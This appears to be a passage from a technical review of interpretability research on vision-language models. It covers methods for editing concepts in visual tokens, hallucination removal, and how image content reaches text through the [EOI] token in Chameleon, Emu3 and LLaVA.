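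Veikherman and colleagues supported the main finding with an intervention that increased attention from the prompt's words to the object's tokens at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. Most errors remained even though the intervention, like the probe, used the object's annotated location, which a model would otherwise have to find.

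## Editing objects in the visual tokens of a language model

Several methods change the visual tokens themselves, rather than making the model attend more to an object's tokens. These edits can make the model describe a red flower as blue or stop mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. They take place after the projector, at the language model's input or in its layers, whereas the "pencil" edit to LLaVA took place inside CLIP.

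### Swapping one direction for another

Most of these methods use some version of the same edit. Let v_A and v_B be directions of length 1 for the concept to remove and the concept to add, and let h be a visual token. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, write the edited token as

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

The dot product h·v_A measures how much of A the token contains. The edit removes that amount of A and adds the same amount of B. Suppose "red" is (1, 0), "blue" is (0, 1), and a token over the red ball is (2, 0.5). The dot product is 2, so the edited token is (2, 0.5) − (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (0, 2.5). A token over the grass at (0.1, 0.5) would barely change, becoming (0, 0.6). A researcher can therefore apply the edit to every token without first locating the ball, but other red things would change too,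 as with the colour swap in SigLIP2.

Directions in real models are rarely at right angles. If "blue" were (0.6, 0.8), the edited ball would be (1.2, 2.1) and would keep more than half of its original red component.

The methods differ mainly in how they find v_A and v_B.

### Directions taken from words

The rows of U, the unembedding matrix behind the logit lens, are an obvious source of directions because they require no labelled pictures.

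*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit lens only to detect hallucinated objects, which the model mentions although they aren't in the picture. The highest probability that the logit lens gives an object's name at any image position and layer tends to be lower for these objects. To edit an object out, the paper's method, ProjectAway, runs the object's name through the language model and takes the vector at the name's last token as a direction. It then subtracts α times each image token's component along this direction, provided the component is positive, and adds nothing in its place.

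With α = 1 the component would disappear. For LLaVA-1.5, the team edited layer 19 with α = 3.5, which turns a component of 1 into −2.5. On 5,000 COCO photographs, editing one object at a time removed 86% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of the real ones. For a second model, InstructBLIP, the figures were 83% and 16%. ProjectAway evidently removes concepts that the picture supports weakly much more reliably than those it supports strongly. In the photograph of the dog and the ball, for example, it would delete a hallucinated leash far more easily than the dog.

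In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated. When Jiang and colleagues used logit-lens probabilities to identify them, the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions of 500 photographs fell 24%, from 583 to 444.

Removing all of an image's hallucinated objects at once did not reduce the number of real objects the captions mentioned, but the captions changed in other ways. One edited caption of a cat in a cluttered room no longer mentioned two people and two chairs, but it gained three suitcases and a pair of shoes. At very high edit strengths, the captions became nonsense.

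Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, tested the rows of U directly as editing directions and found a better alternative. They first looked for the attention heads that let a model read text in a picture. They placed random words over photographs and used the logit lens to measure how strongly each head's output favoured the right word. Disabling the top 10% of heads destroyed the models' ability to transcribe the words. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing instead, the model produced "feathers". The heads apparently turn many kinds of visual content into words, so the team calls them verbalisation heads.

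Each head multiplies what it attends to by one matrix, W_V, and then by another, W_O. Adding up these products over the selected heads gives a single matrix:

L = Σ W_O·W_V

Multiplying a visual token by L puts it in a form that the logit lens can read, even at the language model's input. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens had found relatively few readable tokens, this raised the share by about 40 percentage points. For editing, Feucht and colleagues ran the translation backwards. If u is the row of U for a word, the direction for the concept is

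v = L⁺u

where L⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of L. An exact inverse would magnify the weak, noisy ones, and edits made with it had no effect.

The team then swapped concepts in every image token at every layer. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver" in one photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to resemble a classic car. Its description still included the wheels, licence plate and driver. In another photograph, the model described an ant as an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish. The tractor edit preserved the rest of the scene but also left parts of the tractor, which is a problem if the aim is to replace the tractor completely.

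A language model scored the edited captions of 256 photographs for the presence of each concept, the preservation of everything else, and coherence. The verbalisation directions worked better than the rows of U. The edit worked best when the added concept was several times stronger than the one removed, but at ten times the strength, the rest of the description got worse. Feucht and colleagues report average scores instead of a success rate, so their edit is hard to compare with the others. They tested it only on Qwen3-VL models, with photographs that mostly show a single subject.

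### Why a good probe can make a poor edit

To find directions for colours, Savietto and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes and trained a probe for each of six colours on the visual tokens of three models. The probes were right at least 99.6% of the time on new images. The team then used the probes' directions to make 300 colour swaps in the visual tokens of 60 real photographs, and asked each model what colour the object was.

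They compared these raw probes with two alternatives. A regularised probe keeps only the part of its direction that lies in a small subspace shared by the probes for all the concepts. A class average is the mean of the tokens for one colour minus the mean of all tokens, and it involves no classifier. The table shows how often the model reported the new colour, as a percentage.

| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
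|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Regularised probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Class average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

In Qwen, a probe that identifies colours perfectly gives a direction that changes them in fewer than one case in 25.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose each token is (c + 10n, n), where c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and n is a small disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. The first number is enough to tell the colours apart, because it is at least 0.5 for red and at most −0.5 for blue. A probe with weights (1, −10) cancels the disturbance and returns exactly c. Suppose we swap red for blue in the token (1, 0) by replacing its component along the probe's direction with an equal one in the opposite direction. The result is about (0.98, 0.20), which the probe classifies as blue, but a language model that relies on the first number would still treat it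 as red. Swapping along the class averages, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), instead gives (−1, 0), a normal blue token.

Savietto and colleagues suggest something similar, that probes learn shortcuts which separate the training images but which the model doesn't use in its own computation. Their best evidence comes from a weaker probe that first averages all of an image's tokens. For combinations such as "red square" in Qwen, this probe was 88.3% accurate on new images, compared with 99.9% for the original probe. Yet 53.5% of swaps succeeded with the weaker probe's directions, and none did with the original's. The weaker probe hardly helped in InternVL, however, where raw colour probes had already worked fairly well.

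The swaps of colour-shape combinations had to pass a stricter test. After a swap from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, the model's output had to include the triangle, leave out the square, and still include a third object. Swaps made with class averages passed in 78.1% of cases in Qwen and 75.3% in Gemma, but only 35.9% in InternVL. This test comes close to the full standard for editability, although the images contained only coloured shapes on a white background. Changing the shape of objects in real photographs was much harder, and the best method for each model succeeded in only 20 to 26% of cases.

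### Taking the direction from the decoder

Instead of training a probe and hoping that the model uses the same direction, one can calculate which direction the model's answer depends on. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, do this with a method they call DaP. Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of the ball. With the question fixed, the vector from which the language model predicts its answer is a function f of the ball's tokens. DaP averages these tokens into one vector, v̂, and computes the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how f changes when v̂ changes slightly. If w_red and w_blue are the rows of U for the two answers, the direction is

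δ = Jᵀ(w_blue − w_red)

Among small steps of the same length, a step in this direction raises the score of "blue" relative to "red" the most. In the toy case, J would reflect that the answer depends only on the first number, so δ would point along (−1, 0). Averaging J over several images makes the estimate less dependent on any one image. The edit then scales δ to α times the length of v̂ and adds it only to the object's tokens.

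The team tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B with α = 1, which shifted each token by the length of the object's average token. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer, in percent.

| Source of the direction | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 0 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Class averages | 256 | 39.8 | 42.3 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
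| Trained probe | 256 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| DaP | 1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 27.5 |
| DaP | 16 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |

Here trained probes change colour more reliably than class averages, the reverse of what Savietto and colleagues found. The two studies use different probes and models, but the strength of the edit may also matter. A token's component along the old direction limits how far Savietto's swap can move it, and in the toy case that component is a tenth of the token's length. A strong edit of fixed size can succeed even along a poor direction. So the 3.7% for Qwen shows that a concept that can be decoded can't necessarily be edited, though probe directions may still be useful for other kinds of edit.

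Object names were the hardest to change, as in turning a dog into a cat. DaP succeeded in only 44% of these edits, even though the target names were the four used to estimate J. In four other models, the rate ranged from 17% in InternVL3.5-8B to 48% in Idefics3-8B. For names not used in the estimate, Qwen3-VL-4B's rate fell to 21%. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that identity is hard to change because it makes up a large part of the visual token. This fits the finding that real objects are hard to remove with ProjectAway.

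To measure side effects, the team adjusted each method's strength so that it succeeded 40% of the time, then asked about unrelated properties. When DaP changed a colour, material, shape or activity, it also changed the object's name in 8.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the trained probe. The gap was larger on a broader set of 570 attributes, at 4.7% against 16.8%. Side effects are presumably worse at the strength used for the table, where DaP succeeds about twice as often.

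The benchmark crops each photograph closely around one object, so it provides little evidence about how an edit affects neighbouring objects. A hand-picked example tests this more directly. After an edit to a selected region of a photograph of two sleeping cats, the model described a cat and a dog asleep on a pink couch. The model's vocabulary also causes some problems for DaP. Edits towards "maroon", which the vocabulary splits into several pieces, never succeeded.

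### Removing the tokens behind a hallucinated object

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes hallucinated objects from a model's descriptions without using a concept direction. The model first describes the picture. For each object in the description, EAZY finds the image tokens that the object's name attends to most, usually five in LLaVA-1.5. It replaces all of these tokens with zeros and has the model describe the picture again. EAZY treats any object that disappears from the new description as hallucinated. For the final description, it zeroes only the tokens linked to those objects.

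A model's description of a fruit stand picture mentioned apples and oranges that were not in the picture. The logit lens decoded three of the visual tokens as "apple" and "orange". Zeroing those three tokens removed both fruits from the description, and the new description mentioned kiwis, which were in the picture.

On 200 photographs chosen because they cause hallucinations, zeroing five visual tokens per hallucinated object removed 74% of these objects. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of them, while the same treatment removed only about 10% of real objects, mostly small ones or ones near the edge. On ordinary photographs, EAZY zeroed an average of 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.6% to 38.8%. Its advantage was much smaller on yes-or-no questions about objects, where its accuracy was 85.0% and the best earlier method's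 was 84.9%.

Che and colleagues conclude that a few tokens cause most hallucinations, but some of the effect of zeroing those tokens may come from disturbing the model, whichever tokens are changed. Replacing the selected tokens with neighbouring ones still removed 61% of the hallucinated objects. The main experiments vary what replaces the selected tokens but lack the natural control of zeroing the same number of other tokens. Blanking the matching patches of the photograph worked about as well as zeroing the tokens, so EAZY seems to work by hiding ambiguous parts of the picture, and it offers no way to put a different object there.

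*HulluEdit* (2026) attributes hallucinations to the language model's expectations. It splits LLaVA's hidden states into orthogonal subspaces and suppresses expectations that conflict with the image. In one example, this removes a hallucinated backpack from the description of a motorcycle.

### What each edit needs and disturbs

| Method | What it needs | Tokens it changes | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
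| ProjectAway (Jiang and colleagues) | The object's name | Every image token with a positive component, at one layer | Other items in the caption can change |
| Verbalisation heads (Feucht and colleagues) | Pictures containing words, to find the heads | Every image token, at every layer | The rest of the description changes at high strength |
| Class averages (Savietto and colleagues) | Generated pictures of each concept | Every image token, at the input | Not measured separately; a third object had to survive in the strict test |
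| DaP (de Senneville and colleagues) | A question and 1 to 16 images per concept, with the object's location | Only the object's tokens, at the input | Changes the object's name in 9% of attribute edits, at 40% success |
| EAZY (Che and colleagues) | A first description and the model's attention | About 9 of 576, at the input | Removes about 10% of real objects when aimed at them |

In a photograph of two dogs, DaP could turn one into a cat if someone marked that dog's tokens. The swaps that act on every image token would tend to change both dogs. One could also restrict those swaps to the chosen dog's tokens, but the removal experiments on LLaVA suggest that neighbouring tokens may contain some of its identity.

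### The same edits on reconstruction codes

The experiments in the table all used models with semantic encoders. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Image Tokens Matter*, tried ProjectAway on Chameleon-7B, which takes reconstruction codes as input. On AMBER, a benchmark of pictures with annotated objects, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, a relative reduction of 24%. The drop in LLaVA was similar, although the two tests count hallucinations differently. Directions derived from words can therefore influence which objects Chameleon mentions, even though its tokenizer wasn't trained on captions.

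Wang and colleagues' own method reduced the share to 13.9%. It groups codes that often occur close together or on the same object, then finds codes that belong to a picture's most common groups but are absent from the picture. During generation, it subtracts these codes' contribution from the language model's hidden states. The idea is that codes for a table might evoke a fork because the two often appear together.

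The team's evidence is that absent codes from the largest group are more closely associated with hallucinated objects than the codes present are, by 5 to 10 percentage points. However, this analysis uses Janus-Pro-7B, a successor to Janus. If Janus-Pro-7B described the pictures through a SigLIP encoder, as Janus does, it never received these codes. The result on Chameleon is more relevant.

Both edits to Chameleon only remove hallucinated objects. None of these studies swaps one real object for another in Chameleon or Emu3 by changing a direction in the image tokens. The choice of layer will matter for such a swap, because Chameleon gathers an animal's identity at [EOI], and an edit to the image positions in a late layer might no longer affect the answer.

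## A direct comparison: how image content reaches text in Chameleon, Emu3 and LLaVA

Most of the experiments so far tested either semantic encoders or reconstruction tokenizers, and their methods differ too much for a fair comparison. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra et al., NeurIPS 2025) applies the same tests to models of both kinds. In Chameleon, and less completely in Emu3, image content reaches the text mainly through [EOI], the token that follows the image. In LLaVA, it passes directly from the image tokens to the text tokens. It is much harder to establish whether the tokenizer causes this difference.

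The comparison includes Chameleon in two sizes, Emu3, LLaVA-OneVision (LLaVA below), Janus, VILA-U and Pixtral, a Mistral model that accepts images but produces only text. The tests use a modified version of Emu3. Its developers released one version for generating images and another for answering questions, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating version on about 188,000 examples of questions, captions and instructions to get both abilities in one model.

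### Do image and text vectors mix?

The first test measures how similar the vectors at image positions are to those at text positions. Serra and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with captions and ran each pair through the models twice, once with the image first and once with the caption first. Each time, they took the vector at a random position in the part that came second, so that it could already contain information from the first part.

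In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.1 at every layer. In both LLaVA and Emu3, it started at about 0.2. It rose to 0.5 in LLaVA's last layers, while in Emu3's it fell towards zero before rising slightly at the very end.

The team also grouped the vectors into clusters and calculated a homogeneity score, the fraction by which knowing a vector's cluster reduces the uncertainty about whether it comes from an image or a text. The score was 1 throughout Chameleon and Emu3, so no cluster contained both kinds of vector. In LLaVA it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6. Janus and Pixtral resembled LLaVA.

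Chameleon's text tokens could still draw on image tokens directly, even though their vectors are so different, because attention multiplies vectors by learned matrices before comparing them. For example, if text vectors lay along (1, 0) and image vectors along (0, 1), a matrix that swaps the coordinates of one set would make the two match perfectly. The separation therefore doesn't establish that Chameleon needs a special token, and we need the other tests to determine which route the models take.

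### Where the class of the animal sits

To pass image content to the text, a token must receive attention from the words and contain information about the image. Serra and colleagues measured both, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by the words "This animal is a".

To measure attention, they summed the attention from the words to each position, averaged it over the attention heads, and scaled the results to total 1 across all positions. They singled out every position with a share above 1%. An even spread over Chameleon's 1,024 codes per image would give each position about 0.1%.

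For content, they used neighbourhood overlap, the nearest-neighbour test described at the beginning:

χ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where n is the number of photographs, j runs over the k photographs whose vectors are nearest to that of photograph i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j show the same class and 0 otherwise. With k = 3, a beagle whose nearest neighbours are two beagles and a collie scores 2/3.

Dozens of the 100 classes are dog breeds, so an overlap above 0.4 at Chameleon's [EOI] requires fairly fine distinctions. Unlike the heavily attended 32nd image token, [EOI] meets both requirements.

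Neighbourhood overlap avoids the risk that a trained probe finds a pattern the model doesn't use, but it reflects only what dominates the distances between vectors. If lighting and texture move the vectors at image positions much more than the class does, the nearest neighbours will be pictures with similar lighting and texture, even if a linear probe could still recover the class. The drop in overlap at Chameleon's image positions after layer 10 therefore shows that the class stops being prominent there, but the vectors may still encode it.

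Comparing the models' vectors with a text encoder's vectors for captions, instead of using ImageNet's labels, gave the same result. In the models trained from scratch on images and text, [EOI] matched the captions best, while in the others the matching information was spread over the image tokens.

### Blocking one route at a time

Attention knockout tests whether the model uses these positions. In each layer, attention updates the vector at position i with a weighted sum of content from other positions:

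updateᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here sᵢⱼ scores how relevant position j is to position i, and vⱼ is the content that position j supplies. A knockout sets aᵢⱼ to zero for the chosen pairs and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Suppose a word's attention weights are 0.5 on [EOI], 0.3 in total on the image tokens and 0.2 on other words. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, set the score of a blocked pair to minus infinity, so the remaining weights grow to 0.6 and 0.4. Serra and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero. Taken literally, this would leave 0.3 and 0.2, so blocking [EOI] would also halve the size of the update.

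In these models, each position can use only what came before it. The image tokens come before [EOI], so if the words can't attend to [EOI], nothing stored there can reach the answer through the image tokens. But image content can still reach the words through [EOI] when they can't attend to the image tokens.

In the table, VQAv2 scores measure agreement with human answers. COCO and Flickr30k scores use CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people. The ImageNet column shows how well the models name animals.

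| Model | What the words can't attend to | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | [EOI] | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | [EOI] | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
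| LLaVA | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA | [EOI] | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

To name animals, Chameleon needs only [EOI] from the image. Blocking all the image tokens leaves its score unchanged, while blocking [EOI] makes it collapse. The other tasks also depend on information from the image tokens that [EOI] does not supply, since blocking those tokens lowers Chameleon's VQAv2 score by about a fifth and its COCO score by almost half. This may be because questions often concern a detail and captions often mention several things. For the photograph of the dog and the red ball, "dog" might reach the answer through [EOI] while the colour of the ball comes partly from the image tokens, though nobody has tested this.

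Emu3's bottleneck is weaker than Serra and colleagues suggest when they write that blocking [EOI] cuts the model's performance by roughly half across tasks. The loss is roughly half on the two captioning tests, but 31% on ImageNet and 16% on VQAv2.

They also write that, in both Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the image tokens lowers performance less than blocking [EOI]. The table contradicts this for Emu3 on VQAv2, where the score is 0.42 with the image tokens blocked and 0.48 with [EOI] blocked, a gap too large to be sampling noise with 2,000 questions. When Emu3 answers questions about photographs, reading the image tokens directly evidently matters at least as much as reading [EOI].

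LLaVA's scores of zero also need caution, because many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that couldn't see the picture should still get some right by guessing. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B, tested without images, got about a quarter of its questions on spatial relations right when they considered only the valid answers. A score of 0.00 suggests that the knockout also disrupted LLaVA's ability to produce an answer, perhaps because it removed a large part of the attention update. LLaVA clearly depends on its image tokens, but testing it with a blank picture would better measure how much.

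#### Usual routes and fallback routes

A knockout shows what a model can do when a route is blocked, but the model may not work the same way when the route is open. Salazar and colleagues showed this in models with semantic encoders. When these models name an object, its identity normally passes directly from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt. When the team blocked that route, the information passed through the words of the question instead, and the models still performed well.

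This changes how we might interpret Neo and colleagues' knockout experiment in LLaVA-1.5. The experiment suggested that much of the information about an object normally takes an indirect path, but the information may take that path only when the direct one is blocked.

The same caution applies to Chameleon's ImageNet score, which is unchanged without image tokens. Chameleon might normally use both the image tokens and [EOI] to identify the animal, even though [EOI] alone is enough. The collapse without [EOI] is stronger evidence that the model relies on [EOI], because it shows that the image tokens are not an adequate substitute.

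### Swapping the vector at [EOI]

Activation patching avoids part of this problem because it leaves every route open and changes only what one route carries. As described earlier, Serra and colleagues found that swapping the vector at [EOI] changed the animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

They also compared the model's full list of next-word probabilities after the swap, q, with the list p that it gives for the photograph that supplied the new vector:

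similarity = Σ min(qᵢ, pᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the swap gives "camel" 0.7 and "alligator" 0.3, while a real camel photograph gives "camel" 0.8 and "horse" 0.2, the similarity is 0.7. The measured similarity peaked at 0.86 in both sizes of Chameleon and at 0.70 in Emu3. At its peak in Chameleon, the next-word probabilities after the swap are close to those for the other photograph, so the swap changes more than which of the two names is more likely.

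Swaps in roughly the first third of the layers have little effect, presumably because [EOI] does not yet contain the animal's identity and later layers can still add it from the original image.

This test is fairly easy because the two animals in each of its ten pairs are very different, such as a green mamba and a grey whale, or a proboscis monkey and a Siberian husky. Swapping one dog breed for another would be harder, and the 100 classes in the reading test include many breeds.

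The patching test swaps the whole [EOI] vector, which is too coarse to establish the fine-grained control over the text that Serra and colleagues say their interventions give. Changing the dog while keeping the red ball would require finding the part of the vector that represents the dog, and no experiment has shown that the vector represents the two objects separately. If the photograph contained two dogs, swapping the whole vector would not allow an editor to select one of them.

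### Why the failed swap doesn't make LLaVA uneditable

The knockout showed that LLaVA's answers barely depend on [EOI], so changing the vector there was unlikely to change the animal in the answer. The failed swap shows only that [EOI] is the wrong place to edit. A fair test has to change the vectors at positions that affect LLaVA's answers.

Salazar and colleagues did this by patching all the image tokens at once, mostly in Qwen3-VL-4B. They took two pictures with different objects and the same question, and copied the image tokens of the second picture into the run on the first at a single layer. They left special tokens such as the end-of-image marker alone. Their restoration score measures how far the answer moves towards the second object:

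restoration = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_second − P_original)

The P values are the probabilities of the second object's name after the patch, for the unpatched first picture, and for the unpatched second picture. For example, if the probability of "camel" is 0.02 for a picture of an alligator, 0.90 for a picture of a camel and 0.68 after the patch, the restoration is 0.75.

For naming objects, restoration from copying the image tokens' vectors stayed high throughout the network, while copying the words' vectors had no effect at any layer. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 showed the same pattern. Object identity in these models can therefore be changed through the image tokens. Copying all of them isn't a selective edit, because it resembles replacing the whole picture. However, the swaps described in the previous section changed a single property by shifting the same kind of token along a chosen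 direction.

The task affects where an edit works. For questions about how two objects are related, the information moves from the image tokens to the words of the question in the middle layers, and patching the image tokens after that has no effect. When the prompt for naming an object listed the possible answers, part of the information also moved to the words of the prompt. An edit that changes "dog" to "cat" for an open-ended question might therefore fail at the same layer when the question lists the possible answers.

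These results suggest a trade-off between having few vectors to edit and being able to edit one object separately. Chameleon has a single vector to edit, which summarises the whole image. In LLaVA there are hundreds, but those over the dog are largely separate from those over the ball, so a researcher who knows where the dog is can edit its tokens without changing the ball's.

### Which factor creates the bottleneck?

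Serra and colleagues propose three causes that may act together: the model generates images as well as text, it was trained from scratch on both, and its tokenizer captures local appearance instead of meaning. The models compare as follows:

| Model | Generates images | Trained from scratch on images and text | Reads pure reconstruction codes | [EOI] bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
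| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | No | No |
| Janus | Yes | No | No | No |
| LLaVA | No | No | No | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | No | No |

These models cover only three of the eight possible combinations of image generation, training from scratch and pure reconstruction codes. VILA-U and Janus generate images without a bottleneck, so generating images is not enough to cause one. VILA-U also reads discrete codes, so quantisation is not enough either. Comparing these models doesn't separate the effects of training from scratch and using pure reconstruction codes, or show whether a bottleneck would form in a model that has both but generates no images.

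An earlier version of the paper contrasted models that generate images with models that produce only text, even though it had already found that Janus, which generates images, behaved like LLaVA. The published version contrasts models trained from scratch with adapted ones. That fits the results better, but the same table would equally support a contrast between reconstruction codes and semantic encoders.

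#### How generating images could contribute

In Chameleon and Emu3, the training loss covers image tokens as well as text. The model uses the vector at each image position to predict the next image code, which describes a small patch of appearance, so the later layers may not need the animal's class there. At [EOI], there are no more image codes to predict and text often follows, which makes it a natural place for the model to gather information that helps predict the text. LLaVA's loss covers only text, so its image positions can hold information for the text positions to use. This explanation fits the fading of class information at Chameleon's image positions, but no experiment has tested it.

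If the account is right, Janus is a weaker test of image generation than it seems, because the SigLIP tokens it uses to read photographs don't have to predict a next code. VILA-U is a better test because it uses the same codes to read and generate images. However, those codes also carry caption-related meaning, which might reduce the need for a separate summary.

#### Removing the bottleneck by fine-tuning

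Fine-tuning can remove the bottleneck. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing the words from attending to [EOI]. They trained only small matrices added to each model, and one pass over the examples in batches of 128 took fewer than 120 updates.

By the end, the models performed almost as well on COCO captions and VQAv2 with [EOI] blocked as with it visible. Their performance without the block stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on the same examples without blocking [EOI] didn't remove the dependence on it, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

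The models still take reconstruction codes as input after this training, so such codes don't force image content through [EOI], even in a model trained from scratch. They may still make the bottleneck more likely to form, but fine-tuning a finished model can't show whether they do.

Serra and colleagues interpret the result as a move to more distributed communication. It shows that the models no longer depend on [EOI], but another single position could have taken over its role. For example, the first word after the image can attend to all the image tokens and could pass a summary to the words that follow. Repeating the knockout one position at a time on the fine-tuned models would show whether the information had spread out.

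Because the change is easy to make, someone who edits objects in Chameleon through [EOI] can't assume that the same edit will work after further training.

### Reconstruction codes with a pretrained language model

The most useful model to add to this comparison would be one that was pretrained on text before it learned to read and generate pure reconstruction codes, such as Liquid. Liquid uses Chameleon's tokenizer, so comparing the two would keep the image codes the same while varying how the language model was trained. No one seems to have published a test of [EOI] in Liquid or any similar model.

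*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. The researchers calculated the direction from the average image vector to the average text vector, then removed some or all of each hidden vector's component along it. The models received only text, including formal logic puzzles and puzzles that involve following directions on a grid. In Chameleon-7B, removing the component at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the grid puzzles by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic puzzles by 5.6. Random directions had no comparable effect. Chameleon therefore uses the direction that separates images from text to reason about space, and not only to mark the type of input.

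In Liquid, the effect was strongest at the end, in layer 27. The two models thus depend on this direction at opposite ends of the network despite having the same tokenizer, which suggests that the language model's training history affects how it combines images and text.

That evidence is fragile. Zhang and colleagues calculated Chameleon's direction from its embedding table but Liquid's from hidden vectors, and the larger Chameleon showed an effect only when they constructed the direction another way, in its middle and final layers. The input also contained no images, so the experiment can't show whether Liquid collects image content at [EOI]. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), a later study that includes Liquid, examines hidden states at text positions instead.

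The models that Li and colleagues built to compare tokenizers could provide a much better test. All start from Qwen3 and mark the end of each image with a special token. For each of the two versions of UniTok, the team trained one language model with image generation and one without. These four models vary two of the three proposed causes while holding the language model's history fixed.

The model that combines Chameleon's tokenizer with Qwen3-8B is also suitable. If blocking [EOI] ruined its answers, that would show that the bottleneck can form without training from scratch. If blocking [EOI] had no effect, that would show that reconstruction codes and image generation together are not enough to produce the bottleneck.

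Li and colleagues also followed Liquid's recipe of computing no loss on the image codes when the image came before the text, so their models learned to predict codes only when generating images, mostly from a description. This would make a negative result harder to interpret. If the bottleneck forms because image positions are used to predict the next code, it might be missing here because those positions had no loss, rather than because the language model already knew text. Training another version with a loss on every image code would separate the two explanations.

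A newer candidate, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), adds image codes to the vocabulary of an existing text model and closes each image with an end marker. It uses Emu3.5's tokenizer, which it describes as trained solely to reconstruct pixels. But Emu3.5's developers report that they also trained the tokenizer to match SigLIP's features, and Li and colleagues likewise list a semantic loss. If they are right, Apertus 1.5 combines a text-aligned tokenizer with a pretrained language model, as VILA-U does, so it couldn't be used to separate the effects of the two.

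## Reading and changing concepts in models that generate images

A unified model can recognise a dog in a photograph and draw one on request. It could use the same internal concept for both tasks, or it could have learned the tasks separately, in which case an edit that changes what it recognises might not change what it draws. There is evidence for both possibilities. Directions for broad properties such as mood and colour often work for both text and images, but a model can learn to draw a new face without being able to describe it.

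### Drawing a hidden vector

A model that correctly answers "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" presumably identifies the elephant, even if it never writes the word. *The Elephant in the Question*, from November 2026, introduces the V-Lens, a method for finding this unwritten concept. The lens copies the vector at the word "animal" from some layer of the model and substitutes it for the vector at "thing" in a separate prompt, "a photo of a thing". The model's own generator then draws a picture. If an elephant appears, the vector at "animal" carried enough information to produce one.

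Vectors have different averages and spreads in different layers, so the lens adjusts the copied vector h before inserting it:

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖, where x = h − μ_ℓ

ℓ is the layer that supplies the vector and R the layer that receives it, and μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average vectors in those layers. D multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its spread in layer R to its spread in layer ℓ, and s_R is the typical distance of layer R's vectors from their average. Suppose x is (1, 1) and the two coordinates vary 3 and 4 times as much in layer R as in layer ℓ. Then Dx is (3, 4), which has length 5. If s_R is 10 and μ_R is (1, 0), the lens rescales (3, 4) to length 10, which gives (6, 8), then adds μ_R and inserts (7, 8). All these quantities come from ordinary text, so the lens needs no training on pictures.

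The team tested six unified models. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate discrete image codes one at a time, while the other four use diffusion or a closely related method. In one test, a sentence used the same word in two senses, such as "seal" for the animal and for a wax stamp, and the vector for each use had to produce the right picture. In another, 16 questions described an object without naming it. The table counts only the questions that a model answered correctly without naming the object.

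| Model | How it draws | Words with both meanings drawn (of 20) | Unnamed objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Discrete codes | 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Janus-Pro | Discrete codes | 11.5 | 4 of 6 |
| BAGEL | Diffusion | 12.5 | 10 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | Diffusion | 15 | 10 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | Diffusion | 15 | 10 of 14 |
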